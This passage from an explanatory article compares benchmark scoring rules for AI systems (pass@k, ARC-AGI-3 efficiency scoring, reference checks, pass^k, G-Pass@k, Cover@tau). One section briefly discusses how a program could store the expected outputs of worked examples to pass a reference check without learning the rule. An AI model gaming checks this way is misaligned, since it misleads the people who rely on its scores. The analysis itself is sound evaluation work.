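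Even without feedback, repeated tries weaken the protection that subtasks give. Fifty random guesses at the ten yes-or-no tests would include a fully correct one about 5% of the time. An ARC task with one or two test cases has too few to group into subtasks, so a scorer who wants to withhold credit from P4 has to require the whole task to be solved or add test cases.

### Solved by at least one team

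A running total can also cover several systems. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined result of the 2020 ARC contest to judge the benchmark itself. In that contest, 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one of the 913 teams. The best single entry solved about 20%, and nearly all the serious entries searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written grid operations.

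Like a pass@k score, the 49% depends on a grader who recognises the right answer wherever it appears. With three guesses each, 913 teams could submit up to 2,739 grids for a single test input, and a real combined system would have had to choose three of them without seeing the answer. The 49% is therefore an upper limit on what a combination of those entries could score, and Chollet and colleagues are too generous in saying that brute-force search could technically have achieved it in 2020. The limit wasn't wildly unrealistic, however, since a single brute-force entry later reached 40% on the same private tasks.

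The figure is informative as a description of the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues conclude from it that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 was too open to brute-force search to provide much evidence about general intelligence, which was one of their reasons for building ARC-AGI-2. No team solved the other 51% of tasks. If each of the 913 teams had had an independent chance of only 1% of solving any given task, almost every task would have been solved by at least one team. The entries therefore had largely the same strengths and gaps, as one would expect from variations on one method.

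The human figure to compare with the 49% is 99%, which also counts a task as solved if at least one solver solved it. It comes from a New York University study, cited by Chollet and colleagues, in which ten online workers tried each public evaluation task. The comparison is rough because the tasks came from different sets and there were far more teams than workers per task.

### Partial credit by design in ARC-AGI-3

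*ARC-AGI-3* describes a benchmark of games with several levels, and scores each level by how efficiently the player finished it. Ten members of the public try each game. For every level, the organisers rank the people who completed it by the number of actions they used, and take the count of the person at or just above the middle, such as the third of five, as the human baseline. If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI system needs *a*, the level score is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum. A level that the system doesn't complete scores 0.

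In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The game's score is the weighted sum of its level scores, capped at the total weight of the completed levels. A system that finishes only the first three levels can get at most 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions on each of five levels. A system completes level 1 in 10 actions and levels 2 and 3 in 20 each, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and its game score is (1 + 2/4 + 3/4)/15 = 15%. The table shows how each part of the design contributes to that score.

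| Rule | Score for this game |
|---|---|
| Credit only for the whole game | 0% |
| Share of levels completed | 60% |
| Completed levels, later ones weighing more | 40% |
| The same, multiplied by efficiency *h*/*a* | 23.3% |
| The same, multiplied by squared efficiency (ARC-AGI-3) | 15% |

The paper gives a reason for each part of the score. Squaring is used because a linear scale would give half credit to a system that needs twice as many actions as a person, which the designers thought too much. Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from outweighing short ones, since the sixth level of one game takes about ten times as many actions as the first. The weights limit what a lucky first level is worth. In one game, a player choosing actions at random wins the first level once in 355 tries, which is more often than the designers' general limit of once in 10,000 for a level. Such a win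 is worth at most a fifteenth of the game, and usually much less because of the wasted actions. The testers also stop a system that has used five times the typical human number of actions, at which point completing a level would earn only about 4% of its weight.

The maximum for a single level keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. If people need 20 actions and a system finishes in 2, the uncapped ratio would be 10. But the paper is inconsistent about the maximum, which is 115% in the text but 132% in the printed formula, where the ratio is capped at 1.15 and then squared. In many cases, both versions give the same score because of the limit based on completed levels. The scores differ when a system finishes every level and makes up for a slow one with fast ones. For example, a system that reaches the maximum on the first four levels and needs twice the human number of actions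 on the fifth would score 85.0% by the text and 96.5% by the formula.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the scores of four leading models ranged from 0.10% for Grok-4.20 to 0.50% for Opus 4.6. All four would probably have scored zero under a rule that credited only completed games, so partial credit made it possible to rank them. Over 55 five-level games, a system would score 0.50% by completing only the first level of about four games at the human pace, and 0.10% is less than the credit for one such level. Since ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, differences this small could easily be luck.

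GPT-6.2 has since reached 100%. A score of 100% means that a system completed every level and was on balance at least as efficient as the human baseline. It may still have been less efficient on some levels, because fast levels can offset slow ones. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% through the common interface could come from a system that finishes every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that matches the baseline in 63% of the games and fails at the first level of the rest. ARC Prize publishes a replay of every game, so readers can check which pattern is closer.

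### Partial credit computed, strict passes ranked

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) calculates a partial score but leaves it off the leaderboard. The benchmark tests coding agents on 60 tasks written by senior software engineers, with requests as vague as "Make this faster". Each task has a list of criteria, typically 22, instead of test cases. An AI grader that can run the agent's code marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail. The engineers rated most criteria by severity, and an attempt passes only if it fully meets every criterion in the top two severities. The benchmark has 374 such criteria in total. The partial score, which the software computes as a reward, gives credit for partial progress, weighted by severity.

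The leaderboard ranks models by the share of attempts that pass, averaged over three attempts per task and then over tasks. A strict rule decides whether each attempt passes. Because the score is an average, more attempts would make it steadier but no higher. In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 52.2%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 46.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol followed with 33.9%, and the lowest of the 19 models had 9.4%. The gap between the top two is 3 attempts out of 180.

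Heiner and colleagues are strict on purpose. They give the example of a password manager that has every requested feature but displays saved passwords in plain text. It would meet most items on a checklist, but nobody should release it. They apply the same reasoning to an agent's final report. One confident but unsupported claim can fail an otherwise strong attempt, because a colleague who caught it would start to doubt everything else.

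There is also a statistical reason why a strict score suits these models but didn't suit the APPS models of 2021. The 374 decisive criteria average about six per task. Suppose a model meets each of six criteria independently and with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average share of criteria met | Chance of meeting all six |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.006% |
| 40% | 40% | 0.4% |
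| 70% | 70% | 11.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 53.1% |

These figures are rough because real criteria differ in difficulty and tend to fail together, but they show where on the scale each score is useful. Partial credit separates the two weak models by 20 points, while strict scoring puts both near zero. Strict scoring widens the gap between the two strong models from 20 points to 41. Pass rates on sudo L7 range from 9.4% to 52.2%, so there is little need for partial credit to tell models apart.

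Partial credit may still be useful in training, where a method like GRPO learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. The grader in sudo L7 judges each criterion without being given its severity, and the software applies the severities afterwards. Heiner and colleagues can therefore apply any scoring rule to the stored verdicts, with or without partial credit, and don't need to grade the attempts again.

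## Requiring a program to reproduce the worked examples

Of the four programs for the small ARC puzzle, P3 is the only one that solves both test cases, but it is also the only one that gets a worked example wrong (the one with colour 1). A *reference check* runs a program on the worked examples and compares its outputs with the correct ones. A solver can run this check as easily as a scorer can.

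The check has three uses. A system can use it to choose which of its programs to submit, or to show a model where a program went wrong on the examples and ask for a better version. A scorer can also refuse credit for a correct test answer if the program that produced it fails on a worked example. Only this last use is a scoring rule, since the other two only change what a system submits.

### P3 loses its credit

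With the check as a scoring rule, *c*<sub>*t*</sub> in the per-case formula counts only the programs that solve test case *t* and also reproduce every reference pair. Without the check, three programs solve A and two solve B. With it, P3 no longer counts, which leaves P1 and P4 for A and P2 for B. For *k* = 2,

A: 1 − C(2, 2) / C(4, 2) = 1 − 1/6 = 5/6,

B: 1 − C(3, 2) / C(4, 2) = 1 − 3/6 = 1/2,

and the average is 2/3. The single-program score falls to 0 at every *k*, because P3 was the only program that solved both cases.

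| Score at *k* = 2 | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Per-case credit | 11/12 | 2/3 |
| All cases required | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| Single program | 1/2 | 0 |

Under per-case scoring, P1 and P2 still get full marks as a pair, even though neither has found the rule. P3 gets nothing, although it is right except on colour 1. To make the check reward understanding, a scorer would also have to forbid pooling, and then no program would get any credit on this puzzle.

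If the system runs the check itself and drops P3 before submitting, it draws its two programs from P1, P2 and P4. The three possible pairs score 1, 1/2 and 1, for an average of 5/6. This is higher than 2/3 because P3 no longer uses up an attempt, but lower than 11/12 because the system has discarded its only complete solution.

### Right on the test, wrong on an example

P3's mistake doesn't affect its test outputs because neither test input contains colour 1. The same happens in real tasks when a worked example has a feature that the test lacks. *Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Rocha, Dutra and Costa, 2024) describes an ARC task whose rule is to draw a line from each coloured point to the opposite border and then repeat the lines across the grid. Two of the four worked examples have vertical lines and two have horizontal ones,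 but the test needs only vertical lines. A program that handles only vertical lines therefore fails half the examples but solves the test.

Because of this task, Rocha and colleagues let their system accept a program that fits just two of the examples, since one that fits all four would have to be more complex. They acknowledge that the vertical-only program also repeats the lines a fixed number of times, so it would leave a longer grid unfinished. A reference check would catch the missing direction but not the fixed number, which is large enough for every worked example.

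In other cases, a system fails to fit one of the worked examples. *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) describes a program-writing system that looks for the most compact description of a task's grids. It got every test output right in 59 of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Its program fitted all the worked examples in 57 of those tasks, but only one of the two examples in each of the other two. Ferré counts these two tasks as a sign of robustness. The reference check would exclude them, lowering the share of tasks solved from 14.75% to 14.25%.

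*F3-AGI v4.0* (2026) reports similar figures for another system on the same tasks. The system solved 56 tasks with its first answer, and 53 tasks had a program that fitted every example and solved the test. The other three successes apparently came from programs that failed an example, so the check would lower the score from 14.00% to 13.25%.

The worked examples can also be wrong. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 89 tasks that require a program to transform text strings. By convention, this dataset has no separate test, and a program succeeds if it reproduces all the examples. GPT-4 failed on five tasks, three of which had mistakes in their examples. A reference check on such a task rejects every correct program, because only a program that reproduces the mistake can pass.

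### Programs that fit every example and fail the test

It is more common for a program to reproduce the worked examples but get the test wrong. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) sort the failures of program-writing systems into three classes in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*. The system may be unable to express the right program, it may stop searching before finding it, or it may find a program that fits the examples but fails the test. They consider the last perhaps the hardest to fix, because a richer programming language or a longer search only produces more such programs.

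Three sets of results on ARC-AGI-1 show how often it happens.

| System | Tasks | Tasks with a program that fits every example | Also right on the test | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bober-Irizar and Banerjee | 400 training | 75 | 70 | 6.7% |
| Bober-Irizar and Banerjee | 400 evaluation | 23 | 18 | 21.7% |
| Ferré | 400 evaluation | 69 | 57 | 17.4% |
| *F3-AGI v4.0* | 400 evaluation | 61 | 53 | 13.1% |

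On the evaluation tasks, which are harder than the training tasks, about one in six programs that reproduced the worked examples failed the test. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee give an error rate of 1.25%, but they divide their ten failures by all 800 tasks, including the 702 for which the system found no fitting program. The relevant rate for deciding whether to trust a fitting program is 10 in 98.

The last row also mixes two groups of tasks. *F3-AGI v4.0* used 50 of the tasks during development and added operations to repair near misses on them. All 19 fitting programs in that group passed the test, compared with 34 of 42 on the 350 tasks that the developers had not inspected. The 19% failure rate among those 42 programs is the better guide to performance on new tasks.

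Li and colleagues counted programs instead of tasks and found that about 9% of the sampled programs that fitted the examples were wrong on the test. A majority vote would have discarded only roughly half of these wrong programs, the ones from tasks where most of the fitting programs gave the right answer.

Ferré looked for the causes of false fits in 21 training tasks where the system had found one. The main cause was that the system had broken the grids down wrongly and then found a contrived formula that happened to compensate. The risk was greater with fewer worked examples and with longer formulas. P4 is a mild case of the same problem. It takes the highest number in the grid instead of the colour of the one coloured cell, and on this puzzle the two are always equal.

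A rough calculation shows why both factors matter. Suppose a wrong formula has a 1% chance of agreeing with any one example, independently of the others. Its chance of fitting three examples is then one in a million, so a search through ten million wrong formulas would turn up about ten that fit. With two examples, it would turn up about a thousand. The usual defence is to prefer short programs. Ferré had built that preference into the system, but it did not exclude the contrived formulas.

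A false fit is possible on every task. Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024) point out in *Searching Latent Program Spaces* that if programs can be arbitrarily complex, some program will explain any set of examples, whether or not it is the true rule. For the small puzzle, such a program needs only three "if" lines, each returning the stored output for one worked input, and a last line that returns a blank grid for any other input. It reproduces all three worked pairs but gets both test cases wrong.

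### Choosing which program to submit

Most program-writing systems for ARC use the check to choose among their own candidates. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose 64 rules in words for each of 100 training tasks, condense them to eight, and write eight Python programs for each. Their software submitted a program that reproduced all the examples or, if there was none, the one that reproduced the most. This solved 30% of the tasks with a single answer each, compared with 17% when GPT-4 predicted the grids directly. With one exception, programs that reproduced every example also passed the test. One failure in about thirty is roughly consistent with the 6.7% in the table for training tasks.

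A year later, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* extended the same idea to a vote among thousands of programs. If the programs that reproduced all the examples gave fewer than three different grids, the other programs' outputs were counted too, with more weight for programs that came closer to the examples. In many ARC tasks the output differs from the input in only a few cells, so a program that changes nothing could gain weight in this wider vote. Greenblatt therefore ruled out any answer identical to the test input.

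*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) dropped the strict filter. Its system, SOAR, writes 6,000 programs per task and gives each a vote equal to the share of worked examples it reproduces. The two grids with the most votes become the submissions. In the shared example, P1, P2 and P4 would each have one vote, and P3 would have two thirds of a vote.

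| Votes for | Strict filter | SOAR's weights |
|---|---|---|
| A, right grid | 2 | 2 2/3 |
| A, blank grid | 1 | 1 |
| B, right grid | 1 | 1 2/3 |
| B, 2×2 grid of 3s | 2 | 2 |

Either method would submit both correct grids, since each test input allows two submissions. With only one submission, both methods would get B wrong because P1 and P4 make the same mistake there. The weighted vote would be closer, though, since it still uses what P3 got right.

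SOAR solved 52% of the public evaluation tasks when five models pooled their programs. The right grid was among the candidates for 57.25%, so better choosing could have added about five points at most. (Current models score far higher on these tasks.)

The check is also awkward to apply as a scoring rule when programs vote on the answer. P2 and P3 both produce the right grid for B, but only P2 passes the check. A scorer would have to decide whether one passing program is enough for the grid to earn credit.

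### Feedback for a retry

When no candidate passes, a model can still use the results on the examples to correct its program. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the error message or the incorrect output and asked for a revision, up to three times. Accuracy rose from 24% without feedback to 28% after one round and 30% after three.

Greenblatt gained more from it. For most puzzles, GPT-4o was given the output of the 12 most promising programs on the examples and wrote about 3,000 corrected versions. The score rose from 37% to 50%. Without revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about three points, so going from 5,120 programs to 8,160 probably accounts for about two of the 13 points. The other 11 presumably came from the feedback.

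Ho and colleagues ran the same kind of test on o4-mini, without a memory and with ArcMemo-PS, their store of reusable ideas. After each round, their software ran the program on the reference pairs and passed the results back to the model. The scores are the official per-case scores, with *k* = 2.

| Retries | No memory | ArcMemo-PS | Lead of ArcMemo-PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.17 | 59.33 | 4.17 |
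| 1 | 66.67 | 67.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 69.00 | 70.83 | 1.83 |

One retry adds 11.5 points to the system without a memory, almost three times what the memory adds on its own. ArcMemo-PS loses most of its lead once both systems can retry, and the remaining differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Ho and colleagues suggest that a model with more computing time can rediscover the ideas the memory would have supplied.

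### What "two attempts" means after a retry

With two retries and *k* = 2, a system may write six programs for a puzzle, yet its score is still labeled as two attempts. Ho and colleagues treat only the score of 59.33 as matching the official procedure, which they take to be two parallel attempts without retries.

ARC's attempt limit, however, applies to the answers a solver submits. By that standard, the 70.83 and Greenblatt's 48% are both two-attempt scores. This seems the right way to count, because the worked examples are part of the question and a person would also test a rule on them before filling in a grid. Feedback from the examples reveals nothing about the hidden answer, unlike the right-or-wrong feedback in Chollet's original procedure.

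Methods are easier to compare fairly when they are allowed the same number of programs. One run with one retry writes at most two programs, as do two runs without retries.

| System | Two runs, no retry | One run, one retry | Three runs, no retries | One run, two retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 55.17 | 57.83 | 59.50 | 61.17 |
| ArcMemo-PS | 59.33 | 58.00 | 63.50 | 61.67 |

Retries score slightly higher than separate runs for one system and slightly lower for the other, so an extra program helps about as much either way. But a run with retries ends in one submission, whereas with separate runs someone has to pick the right program. A score of 58 from a single run with retries is therefore more useful to a user without an answer key than 59 from the better of two runs.

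Some systems carry what they learn from the examples over to other tasks, which makes it hard to say where one attempt ends. Ho and colleagues tested a version of ArcMemo that added its own new solutions to its memory every ten puzzles. With two retries, it scored 70.00, compared with 67.67 with a fixed memory. SOAR goes further and retrains its models on the test tasks, using accuracy on the worked examples to select the training material. Pourcel and colleagues report that this adds three to five points. In both systems, a program that fits the examples by accident can affect later puzzles. The pass@k estimator also no longer applies, because the attempts are not independent.

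### How much the rule is worth

Ho and colleagues list "requiring references also to be solved" among the alternative scoring rules they investigated. As with accumulated solve rates, they give no separate results for it, so its effect on ArcMemo's scores is unknown. The best available estimates are the half point for MADIL and the three quarters of a point for *F3-AGI v4.0*.

These effects are small because the check is already so useful for choosing which programs to submit. MADIL solved 83% of the tasks for which it had a program that fitted every example, and only two of the other 331. A system designed with this in mind will submit fitting programs whenever it has them, so repeating the check during scoring removes little. The effect could be larger for a model that writes one program and submits it untested.

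There is still a good argument for the requirement, because a program that contradicts a worked example cannot state the task's rule correctly, whatever it does on the test. Pourcel and colleagues call agreement with all the examples a requirement for capturing the transformation, even though their voting method doesn't enforce it. When a task has one test case and three worked examples, the scorer also has four grids to compare instead of one, and the extra three already come with the task.

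The solver already has the answers to three of the four, so P3 could regain all its credit with one added line that recognises the failed example and returns the stored output. It would then reproduce all three pairs and solve both test cases, and the scores would return to 11/12 and 1/2. It would still be wrong on any new grid with a 1 in it. Programs do store answers in this way when there is something to gain. *ARC-GEN* shows programs from the search for the shortest ARC solutions that store whole grids as large integers, sparse lists or compressed strings. A benchmark that made the reference check part of its score would create a similar incentive.

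A scorer could make the check harder to cheat by hiding one worked example at a time and having the solver predict it from the others. Macfarlane and Bonnet train their neural network this way because a network given the pair it has to reproduce may simply store the output. This scoring rule would also work for systems that return grids instead of programs. However, the solver has to run once for each example, and hiding an example makes the task more ambiguous. Hiding examples also wouldn't expose P1, P2 or P4, since the worked examples in the small puzzle are so alike that a wrong rule learned from two of them also fits the third. Exposing those programs requires an example on which they fail, or a judge who can read a rule stated in words and recognize that it isn't the intended one.

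The rule can also reject useful programs. The program that Rocha and colleagues describe would be good enough for someone whose grids only ever need vertical lines. In a spreadsheet, a user may type a few results by hand and let the software fill in the rest of the column. If one of those results contains a typing error, the program the user wants will fail the check because it doesn't reproduce the error.

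## Requiring success on repeated attempts

Pass@k gives full credit for one success in *k* attempts, and the accumulated solve rate averages over attempts. A *repeated-success rule* tests whether a system can solve the same task repeatedly. It gives credit only if all *k* attempts, or at least a set share of them, succeed.

### Success on every attempt

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed the strictest version, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), for customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, say, to return a water bottle. The agent under test talks to the customer, looks up orders and changes a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. The customer's wording varies between attempts but the request stays the same, so a dependable agent should succeed every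 time.

If a task's attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* succeed with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *c* successes among *n* stored attempts, the unbiased estimate is

pass^*k* ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

which is the share of sets of *k* attempts that contain no failure. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. The formula is the pass@k estimator with successes and failures exchanged, and at *k* = 1 the two scores are equal.

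In the shared ARC example, only P3 solves both test cases. If the four programs are samples from one model, pass@2 is 1/2 and pass^2 is 0, because no pair contains two complete solutions. Scoring the test cases separately would give a pass^2 of 1/2 for A, which three programs solve, and 1/6 for B, which two solve.

The shortcut (*c*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup> overestimates pass^k because it can count the same success twice, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. For test case A, the shortcut gives 9/16 instead of 1/2.

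GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

The same pattern appears in newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results on 507 business workflows, such as insurance and IT support requests. Claude Opus 5 fell from 66.50% on single attempts to 47.53% when all 20 attempts had to succeed, and Kimi-K3 fell from 57.37% to 17.60%. The gap between the two models grew from 9 points to 30.

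Pass^k also magnifies errors in the test. If the simulated customer garbled the request in 2% of conversations and each of those attempts failed, even a perfect agent would score only about 85% on pass^8.

### Success on a set share of attempts

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, made the rule adjustable with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. (The letter has no connection with the name τ-bench.) Their G-Pass@k is the probability that at least a share τ of *k* attempts succeeds. If *r* is τ*k* rounded up to a whole number, the estimate for one task is

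G-Pass@*k*<sub>τ</sub> ≈ Σ C(*c*, *j*) · C(*n* − *c*, *k* − *j*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where *j* runs from *r* to *k*. Each term is the share of sets with exactly *j* successes. At τ = 1 only *j* = *k* remains, and the score is pass^k. When τ is small enough for *r* to be 1, the score is pass@k. A summary version, mG-Pass@k, averages the score over thresholds above one half.

Liu and colleagues drew 48 answers to each problem in LiveMathBench, their collection of competition and examination problems, and set *k* to 16.

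| Model | At least 8 of 16 right | At least 12 of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 76.3% | 67.3% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.9% | 47.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 47.3% | 39.6% | 29.0% |
| Mistral Large | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

These models are obsolete, but the last three rows show how much the threshold can matter. Mistral Large trails Gemini 1.5 Pro by 16.5 points when half the answers have to be right, and leads it by 1.9 when all of them do.

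Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, apply a threshold to the success probability itself. For *m* tasks with success probabilities *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

Cover@τ = (1/*m*) · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> **1**[*p*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ τ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Cover@0.8 is therefore the share of tasks that the model solves at least 80% of the time. Unlike G-Pass@k, the definition has no *k*. A task with a success probability of 0.4 adds nothing to Cover@0.5, but it adds 0.28 to G-Pass@16 at τ = 0.5, because eight or more of 16 attempts will succeed 28% of the time. The two scores approach each other as *k* grows.

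The true *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is unknown, so researchers estimate it from the observed success rate, which can put a task on the wrong side of the threshold. With eight attempts, a task whose true probability is 0.75 has about a 37% chance of succeeding seven or eight times and counting towards Cover@0.8. Estimating Cover@τ accurately therefore takes many attempts per task, especially if many tasks lie near the threshold.

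### Pass@k as a weighted average of Cover@τ

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k can be calculated from the Cover@τ curve. For one task with success probability *p*, the derivative of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is *k*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>, and the function is 0 at *p* = 0. Integrating the derivative from 0 to *p* therefore gives the function back:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*p*</sup> *k*(1 − τ)<sup>*k*−1</sup> dτ = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *k*(1 − τ)<sup>*k*−1</sup> **1**[*p* ≥ τ] dτ.

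The bracket in the last expression simply cuts the integral off at *p*. Averaging both sides over the tasks turns the left side into pass@k and the bracket into Cover@τ:

pass@*k* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *k*(1 − τ)<sup>*k*−1</sup> Cover@τ dτ.

The weights *k*(1 − τ)<sup>*k*−1</sup> integrate to 1. At *k* = 1 they are the same for every threshold, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. The same steps applied to *p*<sup>*k*</sup> give pass^k as the integral of *k*τ<sup>*k*−1</sup> Cover@τ, which for *k* > 1 gives the most weight to high thresholds instead of low ones.

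| Score | Weight on τ from 0 to 0.1 | Weight on τ from 0.1 to 0.5 | Weight on τ from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 57.0% | 42.7% | 0.4% |
| pass@100 | 99.997% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| pass^8 | practically 0 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

A task's credit is the total weight on success probabilities below its own. At *k* = 100, a task that the model solves one time in ten earns 99.997% of full credit, so differences between two models' pass@100 scores come almost entirely from tasks that at least one of them rarely or never solves.

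### Two models that change places

Suppose model X solves every task with probability 0.2, while model Y always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| pass@4 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| pass@8 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| G-Pass@8, at least half | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| pass^8 | 0.000003 | 0.60 |

X's Cover@τ is 1 up to τ = 0.2 and 0 above it, while Y's is 0.6 at every threshold above 0. At *k* = 8, 83% of pass@k's weight falls on thresholds below 0.2, where X has the higher Cover@τ. X's pass@k first exceeds Y's at *k* = 5 and approaches 1 as *k* increases. Y's pass@k never changes, because every attempt at a given task has the same result.

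If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k and pass^k are also at least as high at every *k*, because none of the weights are negative. X and Y can switch rank only because their Cover@τ curves cross.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, reports a result close to this example. In one test setting, a Grok model solved 20 of the 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 17 for a Claude Opus model. But Opus solved six tasks on all eight attempts, while Grok did so on only one. These margins are uncertain with so few tasks, particularly for pass^8, because a single failure in eight attempts reduces a task's score from 1 to 0.

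In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly equal success rates on single attempts, 0.29 and 0.28. When all eight attempts had to succeed, Kimi K3's rate fell to 0.00 but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only to 0.18, which moved Gemini from last place among 11 models to a tie for third. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on both measures, although its score fell from 0.69 to 0.44.

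### What training changes

Dragoi and colleagues developed Cover@τ in response to a dispute over reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Models trained this way beat their original versions on pass@1, but the originals often overtake them at very large *k*. Some researchers concluded that the original models can solve a wider range of problems. Dragoi and colleagues argue that a very large *k* also rewards guessing. On one of their test sets, which covers probability and has only 30 different correct answers, the original model's pass@k reached 1 with 8,192 samples per problem.

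To compare five training methods, they applied each one to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The methods were GRPO, PPO, GSPO, KL-Cov and Unlikeliness. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and GSPO is a variant of GRPO that works with whole answers instead of single tokens. KL-Cov is designed to keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform, and Unlikeliness gives extra reward for correct answers to which the model assigned a low probability.

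The models were tested on problems that differed from those they trained on. In Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated problems, they trained on simple equations and polynomial multiplication and were tested on integration. The OMEGA scores are averages over five kinds of mathematics problem, and the test problems differ systematically from the training ones.

| Method | Reasoning Gym, pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | OMEGA, pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
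|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.67 | 55.67 | 39.67 | 8.34 | 14.94 | 1.10 |
| GRPO | 59.66 | 66.00 | 48.67 | 17.86 | 22.66 | 11.98 |
| GSPO | 56.14 | 57.67 | 48.00 | 18.00 | 20.26 | 15.36 |
| PPO | 57.94 | 60.00 | 55.67 | 18.38 | 22.66 | 13.68 |
| KL-Cov | 58.55 | 62.00 | 56.33 | 28.34 | 33.58 | 23.34 |
| Unlikeliness | 43.98 | 51.67 | 34.00 | 17.02 | 20.94 | 11.94 |

On Reasoning Gym, GRPO leads at τ = 0.2 but drops to third at τ = 0.8, seven points behind KL-Cov and PPO. That gap is substantial, but KL-Cov's lead over PPO is equivalent to two problems in 300. On OMEGA, KL-Cov leads at both thresholds, while GSPO rises from fifth to second and GRPO falls from a tie for second to fourth. All the results come from one small model, so they are better evidence that the threshold affects the rankings than that any method is best.

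A threshold excludes guessing only if it is higher than the guesser's success rate. Cover@0.2 rules out random guessing among 30 answers, but a random guesser succeeds 25% of the time on four-option questions and would score 100%.

More recent studies also found that this kind of training mainly makes a model more dependable on problems it could already solve. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on the 507 business workflows. Its average success rate rose by about nine points, and its pass^5 and pass^20 also rose, but its pass@5 and pass@20 showed no statistically clear change. Measuring only pass@20 would have missed most of the benefit. They recommend reporting the average success rate, pass^k and pass@k together.

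In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with their starting versions, using eight answers per problem. Yang divided the gains into three sources: finishing more answers within the length limit, being right more often, and solving problems that the starting version had answered wrongly all eight times. Newly solved problems, after subtracting the reverse cases, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. For the 16 models whose starting versions already finished nearly all their answers, being right more often added an average of 3.2 points in physics, and finishing more often added 0.2.

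### Estimating the success rate with its uncertainty

A task that a model solves in eight out of eight attempts gets a pass^8 of 1, and the usual formula for the standard error gives 0. Yet the model may well fail on the ninth attempt. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose estimating the underlying success probability by Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of possible values and updates it with the results. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, *c* successes in *n* attempts give an estimate for question *i* of

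*μ*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*c*<sub>*i*</sub> + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For a benchmark of *M* questions, the score is the average of the *μ*<sub>*i*</sub>, and its standard deviation is

*σ* = (1/*M*) · √[Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *μ*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *μ*<sub>*i*</sub>) / (*n* + 3)].

One of the four programs for the small ARC puzzle solves it completely, so the method gives an estimate of 1/3 with a standard deviation of 0.18, rather than just 1/4. The method can also handle graded answers, or use an older version's results as the starting point for a new version.

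With the uniform starting assumption, the method ranks models exactly as average accuracy does. If each model makes the same number of attempts, *n*, the score is the average accuracy multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 2), plus 1/(*n* + 2). Its advantage over the plain average is that it also measures uncertainty. In a simulation with 30 questions, two artificial models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.13%. With 80 attempts per question, the method ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time, and it needed 199 attempts to reach about 95%.

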